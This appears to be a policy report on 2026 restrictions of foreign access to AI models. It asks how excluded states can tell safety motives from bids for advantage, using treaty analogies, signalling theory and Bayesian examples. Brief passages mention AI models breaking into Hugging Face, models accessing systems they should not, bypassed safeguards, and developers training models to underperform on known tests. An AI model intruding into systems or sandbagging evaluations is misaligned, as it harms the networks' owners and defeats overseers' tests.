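The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, contains a similar promise. Article X gives members the right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. The convention has no inspectorate like the IAEA to certify that a vaccine maker in a developing country is doing harmless work. Diplomats spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

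The Australia Group, a smaller club, fills part of the gap. Fifteen countries formed it in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients from Western companies. In the early 1990s the group added dangerous microbes and equipment such as large fermenters to its lists. An American culture collection had legally shipped anthrax to Iraq in the 1980s, and Iraq had used it in its weapons programme. Each member decides on its own export licences but consults the others before approving a sale that one of them has refused.

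The group made it much harder for a government to buy ingredients for a weapon from commercial suppliers, but it could do little about a country with its own microbes and factories. The Soviet Union ran the largest secret biological weapons programme of the period while a member of the convention. Nobody can count the programmes that a lack of equipment prevented, so the evidence of success is weaker than in the nuclear case.

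In the 1990s, critics including China, India, Iran and Pakistan argued that countries that had joined the convention should not face a second set of controls written by a group they could not join. Members of the Australia Group replied that Article III required them to check their buyers and that they refused few sales. The vaccine maker could not test that claim because it could not appeal a refusal to a neutral body.

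India once attacked the Australia Group's controls, but it joined the group in January 2018 and now helps apply them. Its earlier objection was at least partly to being left out. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group whose tasks include finding a way to put Article X into practice.

AI resembles biology more than nuclear power in this respect, because no international inspectors can certify that a hospital in Accra is using a model safely. But non-aligned states have no AI treaty like those covering biology and nuclear power. They can point out that nobody has offered them a bargain, but they can't accuse the producer states of breaking one, because they have not given up anything in return for access to models.

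### GPS and Galileo

Nuclear and biological controls stop goods from leaving a country. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is more like a hosted model, because users abroad depend on a service that the American government can change at any time. Before the United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in May 2000, a receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres, and the US military can still deny the signal in a particular region.

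In March 2002 the European Union approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Most EU members were also in NATO, and the United States had never cut them off from GPS. But French president Jacques Chirac had warned that without Galileo, Europeans would become vassals of the United States. The Pentagon objected that Galileo's signals might interfere with a new military version of GPS, and the two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004. Galileo began service in December 2016. Russia revived its own system and China built another. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

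India also built a regional navigation system. Indian accounts often trace it to 1999, when the United States reportedly refused India GPS data during fighting with Pakistan at Kargil. The story is poorly documented, but many Indians remember it when a foreign government offers them a service.

The European solution would not work as well for AI. Galileo began service more than fourteen years after its approval and was still useful, because navigation satellites do not become obsolete quickly. A language model that took that long to build would be out of date.

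### How states exploit control of a network

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, offers a general explanation of this kind of power. Banks, for example, want to join the payment-messaging system that other banks already use, so most of the world's payment messages pass through a few hubs. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and the institutions to use that authority.

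Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a network's hub to gain power over others. In the panopticon effect, named after a prison whose guards can watch every cell, the state uses the hub to gather information. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from Swift, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. In the chokepoint effect, the state cuts others off from the network. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union ordered Swift to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks.

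Hosted AI allows both. The Ghanaian hospital sends patients' notes to an American company. An American agency might compel the company to hand them over, and an American order can stop the service. These two powers partly conflict, because a government can't watch a customer it has cut off. Using either also encourages other customers to leave, which is how Woodward and Rogoyski interpret the search for other suppliers after June 2026. But leaving is slow when the alternatives are worse, and most banks still use Swift.

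The theory explains what a state can do with a hub, but not its motives. A hospital that loses access sees the same error message whether a government closed the chokepoint to stop a real attack or to win a trade dispute.

### What non-aligned states ask for

In official statements, these states ask for access to the technology, a say in the rules, and the ability to manage without foreign suppliers. Most governments want some of each. The statements below all predate the June order, so they describe long-standing aims rather than reactions to it.

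The United Arab Emirates has put access first. In May 2025 it agreed to a partnership with the United States that included a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In return, it promised to align its security rules with American ones and to keep American technology from reaching forbidden buyers. Woodward and Rogoyski add that it accepted limits on cooperation with China. The deal secures a great deal of computing power, but the chips are American and are supplied on American terms.

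India also wants access but is less willing to depend on one partner. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said governing AI includes ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South, and called for open-source systems. His government approved about $1.25 billion in March 2024 for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing time and supports Indian models. In February 2026 India also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains.

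Brazil has pressed hardest for a say in global AI rules. On 6 July 2025 it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. In a statement on AI, the leaders called for the United Nations to be at the centre of global rules and defended each country's right to develop and regulate the technology. India, Indonesia and the UAE belong to the group, as do China and Russia. Brazil also wants independence in AI, and in July 2024 it announced a programme of about 23 billion reais ($4 billion) over four years.

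Singapore has tried to gain influence through expertise. In September 2024 it published an *AI Playbook for Small States* with Rwanda, based on the experience of other small countries. It also tests models itself, which gives it something to contribute when larger countries write standards. But this approach needs skilled testers, and many poorer countries have few.

The African Union (AU), which represents 55 states, makes all three requests. Its ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy calls for investment in data, computing and skills, and for a stronger African voice in international rules. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion AI fund, financed by public, private and charitable sources, but raising the money has proved much harder than proposing the fund.

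A producer state can grant one of these requests and still refuse the others. The UAE's agreement gives it chips but no vote on when the United States may restrict them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. These give Ghana a voice in discussions about AI, but neither has the power to restore a hospital's suspended account.

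### China's appeal

China has been addressing these complaints for years. In December 2021, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution against undue restrictions on exporting technology for peaceful uses to developing countries, although the United States and many of its allies opposed it. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored another Chinese resolution, which called for help with AI skills and for a non-discriminatory business environment. A year later, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

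Chinese companies have backed up this appeal by publishing their models. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a new version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. The programme had previously used American models.

China's licensing draft of October 2026 is partly consistent with these promises, because it leaves hosted access open and makes it easy to publish weights. But it lets Beijing decide how long this openness lasts. China's position on nuclear exports is also less friendly to outsiders than its speeches suggest. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and used its veto there against India, the largest of the countries it now appeals to.

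### How allies reacted to the June order

The June order alarmed American allies nearly as much. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (Ferren) cites a report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told other G7 leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. Canada had received access to Mythos only that month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who called the order a "massive wake-up call". President Macron gave his warning about the switch, and Britain asked for an exemption.

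These allies had expected better treatment than other foreigners, and the list of trusted partners that G7 leaders discussed would have provided it. Such a list would probably not help Ghana and might even hurt it, because Washington would face less pressure to change the rule once the rule's richest critics had access again. Ferren wants the United States to restore allies' trust partly so that they choose American technology over Chinese. That argument applies to Ghana only if Washington cares which supplier Ghana chooses.

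### The alternatives and what they cost

An excluded state can reduce its dependence in several ways. Most of the costs below are rough estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Option | Cost | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several foreign providers | Extra fees and testing | The laws of the producer states |
| Running open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national service | Foreign chips and future releases |
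| Adapting an open-weight model to local languages | Less than $10 million a model | The developer of the original model |
| Pooling computers with other countries | Shared, but often still large | Foreign chips and the partners' rules |
| Training a frontier model | More than $1 billion for one training run by 2027, plus data centres and staff | Foreign chips and scarce experts |

Almost no country can afford the last option. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs three to five billion dollars and uses 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, and the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. But reaching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, because better methods halve the computing needed roughly every eight months. A determined country could therefore build something like an older frontier model at a modest price, but would still be behind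 the leaders.

Open-weight models offer more for the money. The hospital in Ghana does not need a frontier model to write discharge letters. A small open-weight model could run on its own server, which would also keep patients' notes in the building. For a large model such as Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips, which would cost about $2.6 million at an assumed $40,000 each, before servers, electricity and engineers. That is too much for a single hospital but possible for a health ministry.

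The location of the chips matters too. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Cheaper AI does not necessarily solve this problem. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but a country that rents the service from abroad still sends its data to a foreign company.

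Political decisions could also cut off access to open-weight models. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to defend them publicly, while two leading developers of closed models lobbied against them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If a government waits until it needs a model to download it, the website could already have removed it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights domestically, keeping enough chips to run them, and regularly practising the switch from a hosted model to the stored one. They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producer state.

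A stored model would keep writing adequate discharge letters for years, but it would be less dependable for defending the hospital's network. If attackers obtained a stronger model, they could find flaws that defenders with the old one would miss. Excluded states therefore still have a strong interest in some access to frontier models for network security, even if they prepare well for losing it.

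Sharing computing infrastructure within a region spreads the cost. European countries already share supercomputers, and in 2026 the UAE financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. African states could share a data centre in the same way, perhaps near cheap geothermal power in Kenya, where foreign partners are already developing one. But sharing makes each country dependent on the host and the other members. Britain lost access to Galileo's secure government signal after leaving the European Union, even though British companies had helped to build the system.

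Domestic data centres often replace one American supplier with another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A Ghanaian data centre with American chips would keep running after an order like the one in June, but an export rule could stop it from buying replacement chips.

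### When sovereignty is industrial policy

Governments that distrust other countries' safety arguments sometimes use security arguments to protect their own companies. Brazil developed its computer policy under its National Security Council, and in 1984 it reserved its small-computer market for Brazilian firms. Hospitals and businesses paid well above world prices for outdated machines, and the reservation ended in 1992. The European Commission promoted Galileo partly by promising jobs and sales. Gomez's warning about American models may be sincere, but his company, Cohere, sells an alternative to them.

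India may reasonably want its national AI programme both to provide models in languages that foreign companies neglect and to earn money for Indian companies. Supporting an industry is a legitimate aim if the government admits it, and a country with no engineers of its own would struggle to run even a free model. But storing a Chinese model, an American model and a local one prepares a hospital for a cut-off much better than requiring it to buy only the local one. With only the local model, the hospital would again depend on a single supplier, and the government that chose that supplier might call any complaint a threat to national security.

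## How can an outsider tell a safety reason from a bid for advantage?

An official in Accra who hears that a model is too dangerous to share can judge the motives of those withholding it only by what their government says and does. Economists and political scientists have studied how much weight words and actions each deserve.

### What a statement of safety is worth

A government that sincerely believes a model is dangerous will usually say so. A government that wants to keep the model for its own companies has reason to say the same, because few foreigners will accept a restriction meant to keep someone else ahead. Suppose 99 per cent of sincere governments and 95 per cent of insincere ones would cite safety. If a foreign official initially thought the two kinds were equally likely, hearing a government cite safety should raise her estimate that it is sincere from 50 per cent to about 51.

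Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows something and a listener whose response affects them both, and found that the speaker can convey more when the two want similar things. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, describes the extremes. The speaker can tell the whole truth and be believed if both want the same response to every fact, but the listener learns nothing if the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are.

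Most governments fall between these extremes, and a version of the model shows what happens there. Suppose a model's danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and Ghana wants to accept a restriction exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The producer state wants it stricter by an amount *b*, because strictness also helps its companies. If Ghana believed precise figures, the producer would exaggerate them, so only rough messages can be believable. With two messages, "low" and "high", the dividing line is at

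0.5 − 2*b*

If *b* is 0.1, the producer can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. Ghana responds with a strictness at the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the producer would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying about whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If *b* falls to 0.02, the producer can credibly distinguish five levels of danger. If *b* is 0.25 or more, Ghana should ignore whatever the producer says.

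A warning deserves more weight when the speaker and the listener would suffer the same harm. Ghana, for example, should give some weight to an American warning about criminals who attack hospitals everywhere, but less to one about Chinese companies copying a model, because Ghana may not mind if they do.

### Why costly acts tell more

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways in which leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending something at the outset, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by ensuring that they will be punished if they later go back on their word. A government that restricts access to an AI model could sink costs by paying to repair foreign hospitals' networks, or it could publish an end date for the restriction, which would tie its hands if somebody would punish it for ignoring the date. In Fearon's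 model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes do.

An expensive act shows that a government is sincere about safety only if an insincere government would not do the same. In an example with invented numbers, being believed is worth 10 to any government. Holding an international safety summit costs 4, so sincere and insincere governments both hold one. Restricting its own companies costs a sincere government 6 in lost business, but it costs a government seeking advantage 15, because that government also gives up the lead it was trying to protect. Only the sincere government would impose the restriction, so an outsider who sees it can infer that the government is sincere.

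*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are ones that a government pays now but can recover by keeping its word, such as a deposit returned if it lifts a restriction on time. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a commitment more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low.

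CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four kinds to AI. It counts public promises to test models as tied hands and investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. It warns that commercial companies may think about such costs differently from governments, so one side can miss what the other meant.

Promises to foreigners do little to constrain a government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Voters are unlikely to care much more about a promise to a non-adversary such as Ghana. Patell and Guest add that intentions change when new officials take over, or when the same officials acquire more power. The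 Trump administration, for example, soon dropped its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule. Even a convincing signal is therefore better evidence of current officials' intentions than of their successors'.

### Five signs and how they mislead

Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that it is hard to tell what a state intends to do with a powerful model, because states can easily turn civilian models to military use. The terms of a restriction are easier to observe. Five of them help reveal a government's motive, because a government concerned with safety would accept them more readily than one seeking advantage.

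**One sign of a safety reason is that the rule fits the hazard.** A government worried about hacking would restrict models that can hack and customers who are likely to misuse them, and leave other uses alone, while a government that wanted an advantage would restrict whatever is valuable or whoever competes with it. But officials sometimes use a badly fitting rule because the law gives them no better option, which is how Christakis explains the nationality rule of June 2026. A well-fitting rule can also hide a bid for advantage. The models that are best at hacking are often the best at programming in general, so a government could write its rule around hacking ability and still keep the most profitable models at home.

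**The rule binds comparable users at home, and rival firms.** A careless customer is as dangerous in Ohio as in Accra, and a dangerous model is no safer because the government favours the company that made it, so a safety rule should normally cover them all. The government's own conduct also matters. Mondaq reports that while Washington was tightening foreign access, it proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI it buys however it liked. That looks like a state accumulating power, although most states also keep weapons that they forbid to everyone else. Equal or unequal treatment doesn't settle the question. A government can have an innocent reason to restrict foreigners more, since its police can more easily arrest an attacker at home, and it can hide favouritism behind a costly audit that every developer must pass but that harms small ones most.

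One sign of a safety reason is that the government helps other countries protect themselves. Repairing a Ghanaian hospital's network helps a government that wants fewer attacks but hinders one that wants to spy on the hospital. A government that expects attacks should also be paying for defences at home. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks. This proposal fits poorly with alarm about AI-assisted hacking, though budget cuts can have unrelated causes.

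Sharing can also be a way of gaining power. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will offer different countries different versions of the same models, and that it will be able to expand or withdraw access like any other benefit of an alliance. A hospital given free access on those terms would be better protected against criminals, but it would also be more exposed to American pressure.

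**The government discloses its evidence.** *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify what is said. In those situations, a government with strong proof would normally show it, so one that shows nothing probably has weaker proof. This inference is weaker for hacking and biology, where the proof may show others how to carry out an attack. It is stronger when a government also refuses to show the evidence in confidence to a competent foreign tester. Published evidence can also mislead, since a government can release alarming test results and withhold reassuring ones.

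**The restriction ends when the ability becomes common.** Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a restriction stops few attackers, and a government that keeps it probably has a reason other than safety. Lifting the restriction is weaker evidence of a safety motive, because a government that wanted an advantage would also lose interest once its rivals had caught up, and any government may give in to lobbying.

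Governments will learn what outsiders look for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) assesses signals by how easy they are to fake, how their meaning depends on context, and how that meaning changes once people have an incentive to exploit them. An end date is easy to fake because officials can include one and then keep renewing the rule. A rule that also binds domestic companies is harder to fake, since those companies lose money while it lasts and will complain publicly.

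### A worked example

An observer can combine the signs using Bayes' rule. They start with the odds they would have given, before seeing the signs, that the restriction is about safety rather than advantage. They then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for each sign, which is the chance of seeing the sign if the restriction is about safety, divided by the chance of seeing it if the restriction is about advantage. The numbers here are invented, because nobody has a reliable record of governments' motives from which to estimate them.

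| Sign | Chance if the motive is safety | Chance if the motive is advantage | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds domestic users | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Discloses evidence | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Ends when the ability is common | 40% | 20% | 2 |

An observer who begins with even odds and sees all three signs calculates

1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 correspond to a probability of 12/13, or about 92 per cent. If she sees none of the three, each absence counts against the government, and the same method gives a probability of 20 per cent.

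The calculation assumes that, among governments with the same motive, one sign doesn't make another more likely. That is often false. A parliament may require every domestic licensing law to include published findings and a review date, whatever the ministers want. Suppose that among restrictions that bind domestic users, 75 per cent of those about safety disclose evidence, and so do 60 per cent of those about advantage. The ratio for disclosure is then only 1.25. Suppose also that where both of these signs are present, 72 per cent of restrictions about safety and 60 per cent of those about advantage end on time, a ratio of 1.2. The odds are now

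1 × 3 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 4.5

and the probability is 82 per cent. If disclosure and a timely end followed automatically from binding domestic users, they would add nothing, and the probability would be 75 per cent.

An observer's starting odds matter at least as much. After allowing for the overlap between the signs, an ally who was initially 80 per cent confident that the safety reason was genuine becomes about 95 per cent confident, while a rival who started at 10 per cent reaches only 33 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same facts, so we shouldn't expect any set of signs to satisfy both Beijing and London.

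### The four cases

The table applies the five signs to the main restrictions of 2026. Each entry shows whether a sign points to safety, advantage, or both ("mixed").

| Sign | June 2026 directive | Project Glasswing | November 2026 chip rule | China's Announcement No. 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hazard | Advantage: covered all foreigners, even vetted users | Safety: held back one model because of its hacking ability | Mixed: targets diversion, but by country and amount of computing power | Mixed: bans malware generators, but lists solar technology too |
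| Binds users at home and rival firms | Advantage: covered only foreigners and one company, though Americans also lost access at first | Mixed: excluded most Americans too, but all the partners first named were American | Mixed: exempts American-owned data centres from the five-country licence, but not from the limit on Chinese customers | Advantage: controls exports, not use inside China |
| Shares protection | Advantage: the first exemptions went only to American organisations | Mixed: partners repaired software used worldwide, but small countries had little chance of a place | Unclear: the rule concerns hardware, not network defence | Mixed: leaves hosted access open, which also keeps customers dependent |
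| Discloses evidence | Advantage: published none | Safety: described flaws the model had found, and British testers confirmed its ability | Mixed: published limits for chips, but no measure of diversion risk | Mixed: published a draft scope, but only general warnings |
| Ends in time | Mixed: set no end date, but ended after a repair | Mixed: loosened in stages, with no end date | Advantage: gave listed countries no stated way off the list | Mixed: promises to drop technologies that are no longer advanced |

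Adding up the entries would be a mistake, because the signs overlap and some are much easier to fake than others. Project Glasswing still clearly comes out best. Anthropic had an easier task than a government, since it was deciding about its own product and could choose partners one at a time. It also said it wanted the United States and its allies to keep a lead, so safety was not the only motive even in this case.

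The June directive fares worst, although its timing suggests sudden alarm rather than a plan. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, observes in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was not even enforcing the model export controls it had inherited. An administration with a settled plan to keep powerful models from foreigners would probably have started by enforcing those controls.

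Sincere alarm about safety does not explain why officials did not restrict GPT-5.5, or why they gave the first exemptions only to American organisations. Recorded Future, a security company, considers two possible explanations, a political motive and a fear of Chinese copying. It adds that neither helps customers predict the next restriction, because officials have not said how they decide.

The chip rule is openly about a rival's access to computing power. Its reason is much more persuasive to states that fear what China would do with that power than to states that don't. China's announcement is still a draft, so the best evidence will be which licences the ministry grants. If it quickly approves a Ghanaian hospital's private copy of a model and refuses a company known for selling spyware, the safety reason will look much more credible.

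### Using export controls to discipline companies

A government can also restrict foreign access to a model as a way to control the company that makes it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force and handles its relations with AI companies. In October 2026 an interviewer asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael cited the old limits on exporting encryption. He also claimed that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after someone bypassed its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours.

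The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents the remarks as a vow. In Stan's account, Michael was agreeing to a suggestion and named Justice Department enforcement as another tool. Either way, a senior official described a power over exports as a way to control American companies.

If the US government uses export controls to punish developers for disobedience, outsiders should expect the controls to follow disputes between the two. A hospital in Ghana would lose access to its model because a company in San Francisco had angered an official, and would regain it when the company gave in. The hospital could do nothing to prevent this, and it would learn little from the restriction about the model's danger, since a cooperative company with an equally dangerous model might not be restricted.

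Michael's defenders can answer that safety rules need penalties. If a company refuses to withdraw a dangerous product, forcing it to do so both disciplines the company and protects the public, and by his account that is what happened in June. But he belongs to the government whose decision is in dispute, so his account is not independent evidence. He was also speaking to AI companies and had a reason to frighten them, so he may have exaggerated how readily the government would act. The test is whether officials would use the same penalty against a company that had refused something unrelated to safety, such as a military contract.

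Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had anticipated this problem. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block dangerous models, but only over hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up those dangers. Outside testers would assess each model, and the law would protect developers against political favouritism. A company that expects to pass the tests has an interest in proposing them. Still, the limits would make it much harder for officials to block a model as punishment, which would help foreign customers as well as developers.

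### Is a national lead a safety measure?

Some people reject the distinction between safety and advantage because they think a lead for the right country makes everyone safer. They argue that a developer barely ahead of a reckless rival can't stop to test its model without being overtaken, but one with a lead of, say, eight months could spend five on tests and repairs and still finish first. On this view, denying chips or models to the rival gives the leading developer time to be careful.

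Dario Amodei has made versions of this argument for years. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would share AI's benefits with a widening group of countries in return for their support. Amodei made the connection with caution explicit in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, arguing that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

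*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments should keep advanced chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthen their own supply of chips. But it warns against pursuing a lead that would let one state dominate the rest, predicting that rivals would sabotage an attempt to gain sole control of the most powerful AI.

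Project Glasswing is some evidence that developers use a lead to take precautions, since Anthropic built new safeguards before it offered the public a comparable model. But OpenAI was close behind, and a national lead over China gives a developer little extra time when its closest competitor is in the same country. A domestic rule that made both companies wait would give them more time.

China can make the same argument. A Chinese official could say that American companies are careless, point to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and conclude that the world would be safer if China were ahead. Someone who already trusts the United States will find the American version more convincing, but Ghana can't choose between the two based on the argument alone. Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that his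 plan would hand enormous power to the American military. Amodei has tried to answer this kind of worry. According to The Decoder, his January 2026 essay demands that democracies not use AI in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, but he has no power to make them comply.

A government may also use its lead to go faster. The American executive order of June 2026 set a much shorter voluntary review of new models than an earlier draft had proposed. An administration that valued its lead mainly as time for testing would have had little reason to shorten the review. Officials could reply that the United States would have lost its lead if the review had been long, but then the lead is not providing the testing time that was supposed to justify it.

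A lead may also make rivals less careful. Patell and Guest warn that a government that fears American domination might take extreme preventive action, or develop AI more recklessly to keep up. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the coalition strategy goes against American security interests, whatever one's politics, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control systems more capable than people. Whoever wins a race to build such systems could therefore lose control of them.

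Even if the argument for maintaining an American lead succeeds, it justifies fewer restrictions than its supporters sometimes suggest. It may justify keeping weights from a Chinese developer, but it doesn't justify denying a foreign hospital a hosted model for writing discharge letters. The hospital's use does nothing to shorten the lead, and its payments slightly help to maintain it.

### When motives are mixed

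Most of these restrictions probably have several motives. An official at the Commerce Department may fear hackers, a colleague may want to hold back China, and a White House adviser may want to punish a company. All three can support the same order, so it may have no single true motive.

A more useful question is whether the government would have imposed the same rule for safety alone. American courts use a similar test. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher partly because he had told a radio station about a new dress code, which was protected speech, and partly because he had made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that the board could still win if it showed that it would have made the same decision without the protected speech. The WTO panel in the case between Russia and Ukraine applied a much less demanding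 test, since it did not try to compare the motives.

This test often separates the parts of a restriction that safety explains from the parts it doesn't. Safety concerns could explain why the June directive took Fable 5 offline while Anthropic repaired its filters, but they don't easily explain why carefully vetted foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than American ones. In China's announcement, safety alone could explain the ban on exporting malware generators but not the one on solar-cell technology. An excluded state can accept the parts that safety explains and contest the rest without deciding whether the restricting government as a whole is honest.

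A restriction that passes every test of danger is worth keeping even if a government imposed it for a bad reason. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a person from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. If withholding a model prevents attacks on hospitals, patients are just as safe even if the minister who ordered it was thinking about export sales. Lifting the restriction to punish him would needlessly endanger them.

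Motive still matters. A minister who wants to protect sales will be slow to lift the restriction, generous with exemptions for his friends, and tempted to extend it to harmless models. He is also a less reliable source of information about the danger, and outsiders often depend on him for it. People may also reasonably resent being used. A Ghanaian hospital may give up a tool as a sacrifice to protect patients everywhere, but it has been tricked if the real purpose was to help an American competitor.

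A government's bad motive is therefore a poor reason to reject a restriction that independent evidence supports, but it is a good reason not to rely on that government's word that the restriction is still needed later. If outside testers confirm that a model can shut down hospitals and that no open-weight model can do the same, Ghana should want the model kept from criminals even if it distrusts Washington. It should also ask the testers to check again in six months, because the danger may have passed by then and the minister will still have the same motive to keep the restriction.

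## What arrangements would make a restriction credible to those it excludes?

If Ghana wants outside testers to check a restricted model after six months, someone has to give them the model, and the restricting government needs a reason to act on what they find. A government can arrange both before any dispute begins. It can publish the level of danger at which it will restrict a model, admit foreign testers, set an end date, hear appeals, and help foreign defenders while the restriction lasts. All of these steps signal good faith because they would hinder a government that wanted only an advantage.

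### Thresholds published in advance

A threshold specifies how dangerous a model must be before the government restricts it. If the government publishes the threshold before anyone knows which model will cross it, officials have less room to target a company they dislike or a product they want to keep at home. For example, the threshold might cover any model that, with its safeguards off, takes over a defended test network in at least five of ten attempts, provided that no open-weight model has succeeded in more than one. The open-weight condition bases the restriction on the risk a model adds beyond what available open-weight models already pose.

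The American threshold is secret. The administration reportedly finished a framework for covered frontier models in early August 2026 and declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A Ghanaian official therefore can't tell whether an American developer may share a model with her government, let alone what would lead Washington to withdraw it.

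Published thresholds go out of date quickly. Completing The Last Ones, for example, would have been a sensible threshold in March 2026 but not in July. A developer might also train its model to do badly on a known test. The government can make that harder by publishing a description of the test network but keeping the network itself secret.

A government can also choose a threshold that suits its own industry from the start. The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is public, but it benefited the United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted most of the treaty.

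### Testers whom the government does not control

Outside testing answers the suspicion that officials have invented or exaggerated the danger. Britain's AISI comes closest to providing it for American models, but a government can easily interfere. When the White House asked developers in the autumn of 2026 to hold back new models from AISI, a senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

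The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Kenya also has a safety institute, but a Kenyan minister might not have the same influence in Washington. Developers submit models to AISI voluntarily, so it also has some reason to judge this model leniently if it wants access to the next one.

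Auditors hired by the companies are a weaker substitute. Six American companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such an auditor might notice a model accessing systems it shouldn't. But the auditor works for the developer and has not been asked to judge whether a foreign user, such as a hospital in Ghana, should lose access.

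A better rule would make the restriction depend on the testing. If the restriction lapsed unless foreign testers received the model within two weeks, a government that wanted to keep the restriction would have to let them test the model.

### When the proof is itself dangerous

The best proof that a model can break into hospital networks is a working attack, which a government can't safely publish. It could instead show the evidence to outside experts in confidence. Before the invasion of Iraq, such experts judged secret evidence quickly but could not make anyone act on their judgement. American and British officials had claimed that Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger. When the United States gave the IAEA the documents behind the claim, the agency's experts soon recognised them as forgeries. Its director general told the UN Security Council so on 7 March 2003, but the invasion began within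 two weeks.

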